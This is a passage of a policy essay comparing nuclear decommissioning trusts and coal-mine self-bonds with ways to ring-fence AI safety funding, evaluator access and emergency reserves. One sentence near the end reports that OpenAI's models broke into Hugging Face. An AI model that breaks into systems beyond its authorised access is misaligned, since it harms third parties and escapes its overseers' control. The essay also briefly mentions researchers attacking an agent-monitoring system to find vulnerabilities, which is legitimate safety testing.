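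Estimated dismantling costs also rose by more than $4.6 billion in two years, while the funds lost $4.4 billion, according to an Associated Press analysis in the Washington Examiner's *NRC to send shortfall letters to 30 atomic plants*. The rising costs would have created a shortfall even if the market had stayed flat.

Owners were slow to close the gaps, fixing only one of the 27 within three months and leaving six open after a year (Boger 2011, *NRC Decommissioning Funding Workshop*). By the end of 2012, the funds had recovered to $45.7 billion and four reactors were short (Leeds 2013, *Summary Findings Resulting from the Staff Review*). Investment gains closed the gap at Palisades and Point Beach 2, and parent companies increased their guarantees for Perry and Beaver Valley 1. The owner of a fifth reactor, Limerick 1, settled an older shortfall by getting permission to charge customers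 more and providing another guarantee.

Guarantees are cheap because they put no money in the trust. Covering all 27 gaps with them would have cost the owners at most $27 million after tax. The NRC's patience worked out because markets recovered and nearly all of these reactors had years left to run. A reactor that had to close in 2009 could not have waited for the recovery.

### A trust in a bankruptcy

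Perry and Beaver Valley 1 soon provided a harder test. Their owner, FirstEnergy Solutions, a power company in Ohio and Pennsylvania, announced on 28 March 2018 that it would close them and two other reactors within three years. It filed for bankruptcy three days later.

The Environmental Law and Policy Center, a campaign group, asked the NRC to fine the owners and suspend their licences, arguing that the trusts were too small and would not have time to grow before the plants closed. The NRC refused because the 2017 funding reports showed no shortfall (*FirstEnergy Corp.; FirstEnergy Solutions; FirstEnergy Nuclear Generation, LLC; FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company*, 2019). Those reports predated the decision to close the plants early, so they didn't fully address the objection.

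The company's creditors still could not reach the money. In a bankruptcy, creditors share what the company owns, but money in a properly drafted trust is held for the trust's purpose, and the company has at most a claim on whatever remains when the work is finished. The trustee could pay only for decommissioning and running costs, or move the money to another form of protection that the NRC accepted.

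The owners also had to keep following the NRC's rules throughout the case, and anyone taking over the reactors needed the agency's approval, which involves a check on decommissioning money. The Justice Department represented the NRC in court, partly to preserve the trusts. An NRC spokesperson described this procedure within days of the filing in Ideastream Public Media's *Fed Rules Set Aside Funding for Nuke Cleanup* (2018).

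FirstEnergy Solutions left bankruptcy in February 2020 as a new company, Energy Harbor. By then Ohio had passed a law subsidizing the company's two nuclear plants there, and none of its four reactors closed. The trusts remained intact through the bankruptcy, but because the reactors kept running, nobody found out whether the balances would have covered an early closure.

The Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2001 and again in 2019, when it faced wildfire claims that it thought could exceed $30 billion. Its creditors did not get the decommissioning trusts for its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in either bankruptcy.

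Holtec, which buys closed reactors and dismantles them, tells the public that its trusts would survive its bankruptcy and that a new owner could not divert the money without a specific exemption from the NRC. The company has an interest in reassuring its neighbours, but its description matches the rule. The exemption is still a loophole, because the NRC has let several owners of closed plants spend trust money on storing used fuel, a cost that the agency's minimum funding formula leaves out.

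### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires a coal company to post a bond before it gets a permit to mine. The bond must be large enough to pay for the regulator to hire someone else to restore the land. Most companies either buy a surety bond, under which an insurer pays if the company doesn't, or deposit cash or other assets.

The Act also lets regulators accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise backed by its balance sheet. Under the federal rules, a company can qualify with a good credit rating or by passing a test of its accounts. One version of the test requires a net worth of at least $10 million, liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth, and short-term assets of at least 1.2 times short-term liabilities. A company's self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its net worth in the United States. Self-bonding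 costs the company almost nothing, since it pays no premium and sets no cash aside.

The financial test for self-bonding relies on accounts from before a company's trouble starts. When a company fails the test, the regulator has to ask for a real bond from a business that insurers no longer trust. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha Natural Resources, one of the country's largest coal producers, that it no longer qualified and had 90 days to replace its self-bonds. Alpha had not replaced them when it filed for bankruptcy in August. Arch Coal filed in January 2016 and Peabody Energy, the biggest of the three, in April. All three had borrowed heavily to buy other mining companies in 2011, before coal prices fell.

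Wyoming, which has the country's largest coal mines, had the most at stake. In each case it settled for a priority claim, a right to be paid before most other creditors if the company collapsed during the bankruptcy.

| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming, $ million | Priority claim, $ million | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 411 | 61 | 15% |
| Arch | 486 | 75 | 15% |
| Peabody | 728 | 127 | 17% |
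| Total | 1,625 | 263 | 16% |

Wyoming could have ordered the companies to stop mining, but a closed mine earns no money for its own restoration, and the state relied on coal for jobs and taxes. Russell had seen the same problem with nuclear plants twenty years earlier.

Wyoming did not have to pay for the cleanup. Arch left bankruptcy in October 2016 and Peabody in April 2017, both with surety bonds in place of their self-bonds. Contura Energy, a new company that took over Alpha's Wyoming mines, also switched to surety bonds. The companies could make this change because the mines were still worth running and lenders had written off billions of dollars of debt. If the mines had been worthless, the state would have had a priority claim to 16 cents for each dollar of self-bond, and might not have collected all of that.

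Those two former Alpha mines went through another bankruptcy in July 2019, when their next operator, Blackjewel, ran out of money and abruptly sent its miners home. This time Contura's surety bonds still covered the land.

Surety bonds depend on the insurer's ability to pay, and a few insurers write many of them. In 2020 West Virginia's regulators asked a court to appoint a receiver for ERP Environmental Fund, a failing coal company. They feared that taking over ERP's mines would overwhelm the state's cleanup fund, even though the company had surety bonds.

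The federal coal regulator urged states in 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds, then withdrew the advice in 2017 under a new administration. GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress abolish self-bonding, but Congress did not remove the option from the 1977 Act. Wyoming tightened its own rules in 2019.

### Why the trusts held and the self-bonds did not

Reactor owners and coal companies both had to provide financial protection for cleanup to get government permission to operate. That condition alone was not enough to protect the money. It worked for the reactors because it required most owners to hand money to an outsider while they could still afford it. The three coal companies were allowed to meet it with their own promises, although the regulator was trying to insure against those companies failing.

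Early payments help even if the company never finishes making them. Suppose Alpha had been required to pay its $411 million into a trust in equal instalments over 20 years, about $20.6 million a year, and had gone bankrupt halfway through. Before investment returns, the trust would have held about $206 million for Wyoming, more than three times the priority claim the state negotiated.

Parent company guarantees are the nuclear system's equivalent of self-bonding, and they also depend on a financial test. Owners used them to fill funding gaps after 2008, when making deposits would have strained their finances most. If the guarantor fails together with the plant's owner, the regulator has little beyond the trust balance. Guarantees are a weak substitute for deposits, and a regulator that accepts them should treat them as temporary.

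The trusts also succeeded partly because most reactor owners could add the cost of decommissioning to customers' electricity bills, while coal companies had to sell at the market price. The 2009 review showed how much worse reactor owners fared without that income. An outside trust protects money from an owner's creditors, but someone must still be able to pay into it.

### The trusts in 2026

*Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (Kock 2026) reported no shortfalls at any of the 94 operating reactors at the end of 2024. Their trusts held about $84 billion, an average of nearly $900 million per reactor. Owners were already dismantling another 23 reactors, whose trusts held $11.5 billion. Owners are thus much better prepared for a market crash than they were in 2008, though some of the money may be meant for costs that the NRC's minimum excludes, such as used fuel.

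The next round of reports, due by 31 March 2027, will reflect the fall in technology shares in autumn 2026. The NRC plans to announce the results in a shorter notice but still publish a table of each reactor's fund. Its new licensing rules, set out in eCFR's *§ 53.1060 Reporting and recordkeeping requirements*, still require reports every two years.

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan was closed by its previous owner in 2022. Holtec took it over to dismantle it but decided to restart it, and in August 2025 the plant returned to the NRC's oversight for operating reactors. Its owner now has to report on its decommissioning fund every two years instead of annually, and the next report is due in March 2028, according to HDI, Holtec's decommissioning company.

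Critics have mostly objected to the size of the funding target. GAO pointed out that the NRC's minimum formula relied on information more than 30 years old. The NRC replies that its minimum is meant to secure most of the money and that estimates for individual plants are more accurate. Until an owner prepares such an estimate, though, a fund can pass the review and still be too small.

### A bill with a price

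Regulators can set a target for decommissioning because engineers know roughly what the work involves. For the 1988 rule, the NRC used studies in which engineers listed the jobs needed to dismantle two actual plants and estimated the cost of crews, tools and waste disposal. Commenters on the draft rule cited figures from $126 million to $3 billion a reactor. The NRC called the estimates of $600 million and above unreasonably high. The $600 million figure was in 2015 prices, and the commenter who suggested $3 billion gave no data to support it.

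The agency contrasted decommissioning, which relies on established techniques, with the cleanup at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. That cleanup was the first of its kind, and the early estimates were based on very limited knowledge of conditions inside. Long-horizon safety research looks more like the Three Mile Island cleanup. Nobody can list the experiments that will make a technology safe, or say when the work is finished, so a regulator has no obvious amount to demand.

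A decommissioning trust can refuse nearly all payments until the plant closes, which makes misuse easy to spot. But research needs money every year, and a trustee has to judge whether each proposed project really is safety research. OpenAI's argument over which work counts towards its computing pledge shows how hard that can be. An outside trustee would at least make that judgement without the company's budget in mind.

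The trusts also do not protect spending on current safety. An owner with a full decommissioning fund can still cut inspections at a working reactor, much as BP cut them at its Texas City refinery, and only the NRC's inspectors are there to prevent it. The trusts protect only decommissioning, which the owner would otherwise have strong reason to neglect because the plant no longer sells electricity by the time the work is due.

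## Ways to protect AI safety funding, tested on one shock

Unlike reactor decommissioning, AI safety research has no engineers' estimate of its cost. Most laws that cover AI developers don't specify a funding amount, and the proposals that specify one give nobody the power to collect it.

### Who could make a developer pay

The best-known target for safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of what it spent on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.2 billion, not counting salaries. No law or contract requires companies to meet the target, so a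 company that ignores it risks only criticism.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different kind of promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), in which a developer would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm such AI might do. Signing early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay, and a well-drafted contract could let an outsider enforce it. But the company would owe money only if its profits were enormous, so Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, would have owed nothing.

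In Europe, some AI companies have a duty to spend on safety, though a vague one. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and in 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply. Signatories must ensure "adequate resources" for managing serious risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out, but the Act is binding and the Commission enforces it. The Commission could ask a signatory to justify a deep cut in safety spending, but it would have no figure to compare the remaining budget with when arguing that it was inadequate.

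California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, does not set a minimum level of safety spending. The California Legislature's summary of the bill lists duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so if a company wrote a minimum safety budget into its framework, the attorney general could enforce it. The company could later remove the minimum, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

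New York comes closer to making developers pay. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Because the law covers frontier models developed or operated in New York, a developer cannot take its fees to a friendlier regulator, as American banks can, without leaving the state's market. The assessments protect the state's oversight budget but not the developers' own research budgets.

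Companies have also pooled money voluntarily. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. It had just over $10 million. An independent organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money itself since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund lost its independent administrator even though none of the companies had failed. A trust deed can keep control from passing to the companies' own association by naming a successor trustee in advance.

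| Proposal or rule | What a developer must pay for | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use | Nobody |
| Windfall Clause | Public benefit, from extreme profits only | Anyone the contract allows to sue |
| EU code of practice | "Adequate resources" for managing risk | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No set amount | State attorney general |
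| New York's RAISE Act | The state's oversight | Department of Financial Services |
| AI Safety Fund | Outside research, voluntarily | Nobody |

A prepaid safety trust, like those that nuclear reactor owners use, would go further than any of these. Neither state's law requires a developer to prove that it has set money aside, so such a trust would need new legislation or a company willing to bind itself.

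### One company through a slump

This section tests the main rules on a hypothetical developer. Its revenue rises from $20 billion in the first year to $30 billion in the second and $40 billion in the third, then falls to $24 billion for two years after customers leave. The company wants to spend about $1 billion a year on safety, or 2.5% of peak revenue.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
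|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 2.5% of this year's revenue | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2.5% of the three-year average | | | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Same, but never decreasing from the year 3 peak of 1.00 | | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trust of 3 billion in cash, paid in by the end of year 3 | | | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same trust in company shares that fall 60% | | | | 1.00 | 0.20 |

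Setting safety spending as a share of current revenue gives no protection, because safety spending falls by 40% when revenue does, a relative cut of 1. The proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety has the same flaw at a larger scale. If this company spent 30% of its revenue on AI research and development, a third of that would fall from $4 billion in year three to $2.4 billion in year four.

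The three-year average keeps the budget nearly level through the worst of the slump, mostly by moving money between years. Over years three to five it pays $2.27 billion, almost the same as the $2.20 billion paid under the current-share rule. It pays a quarter less at the peak, and if revenue stayed at $24 billion it would fall to the same $0.60 billion in year six. Like a university's payout rule, it delays the full cut by about two years. The average suits a steady business better than a booming one. If a company's revenue doubles every year, its three-year average is only 58% of current revenue, so the rule would cut safety spending by over 40% for as long as the boom lasted. Paying the higher of the current share and the average avoids this, and gives $1.00 billion, $0.78 billion and $0.73 billion in years three to five.

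A no-decrease rule holds the budget at $1 billion in year four, or 4.2% of revenue. But managers who know they can never cut the budget may be slower to raise it. If caution had kept it at $0.75 billion in year three, the rule would have protected only that amount. The rule also works only if someone can stop the board from repealing it, and it gives no protection in a bankruptcy.

The cash trust pays $1 billion a year through year six, whether the company recovers, collapses or passes to an owner who dislikes safety research. If the trust held company shares instead, its $3 billion would shrink to $1.2 billion, enough for one year and about ten weeks of the next. But cash is expensive for the company. The $3 billion is 7.5% of revenue if the company pays it all in year three, or 3.3% if it spreads the deposits over the first three years, in addition to its safety spending in those years.

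### Computing power for research

A billion dollars does not protect research if the researchers cannot get chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. Cash in a trust buys more computing over time because chips become cheaper for the same work. Bengio and colleagues estimate an improvement of 1.4 times a year, so $1 billion would buy 2.7 times as much computing after three years. But a trustee can only rent ordinary chips on the open market and cannot buy access to a company's unreleased models, which many safety researchers most need to study.

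A floor on computing power therefore has to bind the company itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out where the computing power for safety research should come from, and when. In the model, a single planner divides a lab's computing power between AI progress, safety research and serving customers during a period of very fast progress. In the baseline case, the planner may give up customer services worth 11.5% of those in a reference plan. Taking that computing power from customers early came within 0.91 percentage points of the best tested rule that could also cut other research.

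The result favours giving safety its computing power early, which OpenAI's 2023 pledge did not require. But the model values customer services equally at every date, whereas a company losing customers will try hardest to keep the rest. It also assumes that how much safety researchers learn depends on their share of the computing power, not the amount. If the amount matters, a company whose supply of chips is shrinking needs to give safety a larger share to keep safety research going at the same pace.

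A company could set a workable floor by reserving a share of the computing power it runs each quarter for safety teams, so that they don't have to request it. An auditor can check this share from usage logs, which is easier than checking a multi-year promise.

Researchers outside the companies need money paid in advance more than they need a spending floor. Britain's Alignment Project made its first awards in early 2026, giving £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI committed £5.6 million to the fund, equal to about a fifth of those awards, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Once a company has paid into a pooled fund, it cannot withdraw the money over an unwelcome result, but the next round still depends on the companies wanting to give again.

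### How outside evaluators are paid

Evaluators test models and check a company's safety claims, so they need independence from the company as well as money. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI, gets nearly all its income from donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies or from donors acting on behalf of those companies' employees. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

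This spread of donors protects METR from any one company's slump. It also keeps METR from receiving the shares that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged to give away. METR still depends on the companies for large quantities of free tokens (the units in which companies measure use of their models) and for permission to assess their internal systems.

Other evaluators have made different choices. Epoch AI, a research group, gets most of its money from grants but also accepts some from AI companies such as Google, according to *Support Us*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, though this is an expectation rather than a pledge. In *Partnering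 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic also said pooled or government money would be better than paying its own evaluator.

That month, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings and should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture may struggle to meet the second condition because it makes much of its money helping businesses use AI.

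### What evaluators are allowed to see

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic calls the access "employee-like". It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions, and it made extensive ones in the first report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

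OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Altman had offered outside researchers employee-level access, but the programme that followed in November looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail.

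- Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and workspace.
- Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI decides on any request for more.
- It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask for other redactions.
- The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

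Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth over $5 billion.

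Even limited access can be productive. In October 2026 two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported finding several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

Giving evaluators access costs a company little, so a quarrel or a change of leadership threatens that access more than falling revenue does. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that evaluators who hope to be invited back may soften their findings, and that the forum's detailed independence standard cannot prevent this. He adds that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donations remove one source of pressure on evaluators, who would still want to be invited back.

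Neither New York's law nor California's gives evaluators a legal right of access. Lawmakers dropped compulsory third-party audits from New York's law, and California's is narrower than earlier proposals that included them, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An evaluator's best protection is therefore a multi-year contract that the company cannot end without notice and that lets the evaluator publish what it asked for and what the company refused. Transluce has secured that right to publish, but only for six weeks of work.

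### A reserve for emergencies

Preparedness money may sit unused for years and then run out in two weeks. OpenAI's revenue was growing when it stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026. The invented company would find a similar decision much harder in year four. If it also had to withdraw its products for two weeks, it would lose about $0.9 billion in sales, almost as much as its peak annual safety budget.

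A percentage rule cannot cover emergencies, because their cost does not depend on the year's revenue. The company needs a separate reserve in cash or short-term government bonds. It could fill the reserve in good years through a rule like the Windfall Clause, but with a far lower threshold. Setting aside 10% of each year's increase in revenue would have saved $1 billion in each of years two and three and required nothing in year four.

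Someone also has to decide when to release the money. Bengio and colleagues recommend "if-then" commitments, in which a company states in advance which safety measures it will take if tests find a particular dangerous ability. A reserve could pay for those measures when the tests find that ability. The incident reports that California and New York require, which New York companies must file within 72 hours, could serve as a second trigger, since a company that has reported an emergency to the state cannot easily deny afterwards that it happened.

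### Spending to meet a quota

Any fixed amount tempts managers to spend money just to meet the target. British departments did this when aid was growing towards 0.7% of national income. AI developers could do it even more easily, because they can use up a computing quota overnight by running more tests than anyone will read. A sudden rise to a third of research budgets would be especially wasteful. Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Publications are only a rough guide to budgets, but no company could quickly find enough good safety researchers to spend that much well. AI systems that do research themselves weaken this objection, since they can use computing power to run experiments, but people still have to decide which results to believe.

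The remedy is to let unspent money accumulate. English councils that did this with their public health grants lost £200 million to the Treasury, so the surplus has to go to a trustee whom the company's finance department cannot overrule. The quota then sets how much the company gives up each year, and the researchers decide when they can spend it well.

### Relabelling

A company can also meet a quota by changing what it counts. Bengio and colleagues' list of safety work includes making models behave reliably in new situations, which customers will pay for anyway, and reducing bias. Monitoring is a bigger loophole. If a company monitored all its research at OpenAI's 20% overhead, monitoring would make up a sixth of the total computing used for both. Counting it as safety work would get the company halfway to a one-third quota without funding any long-term experiments.

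Separate funding floors for research, evaluation and preparedness would stop one kind of safety work from filling the quota for the others. A useful test for the research floor is whether the company would still do the work if no current product or legal duty depended on it. An outside reviewer should apply the test to a sample of projects each year. Some cases will be arguable, and a strict definition may exclude good research that is also profitable. That would do little harm, because the company has other reasons to fund profitable research. The floors would also need a maintenance-of-effort rule, or the company could meet them by renaming work it already does.

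### Flexibility in an emergency

The last objection is that a protected budget limits managers' freedom when they most need it. As with Britain's ring-fences, this depends on how much is protected. Suppose the invented company spends everything it earns. If it holds safety at $1 billion in year four, everything else falls by 41% instead of 40%. If it holds safety at $4 billion, as the proposal for a third would imply at the peak, everything else falls by 44%. A company that could survive a 40% cut but not a 44% one has a fair complaint, particularly if a less careful rival would take over its customers.

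An emergency can also change which safety work is most useful. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, researchers who were studying problems five years away may have been more useful helping to contain the models. A rule should let a company borrow from the research floor in such a case. The company would have to tell its trustee what the emergency is within days, take no more than, say, half of the year's research money, and repay it within 12 months. Britain's "temporary" cut to aid had no end date, and a deeper cut followed. A company with a fixed repayment date would have to ask for a new exception to keep the money longer.
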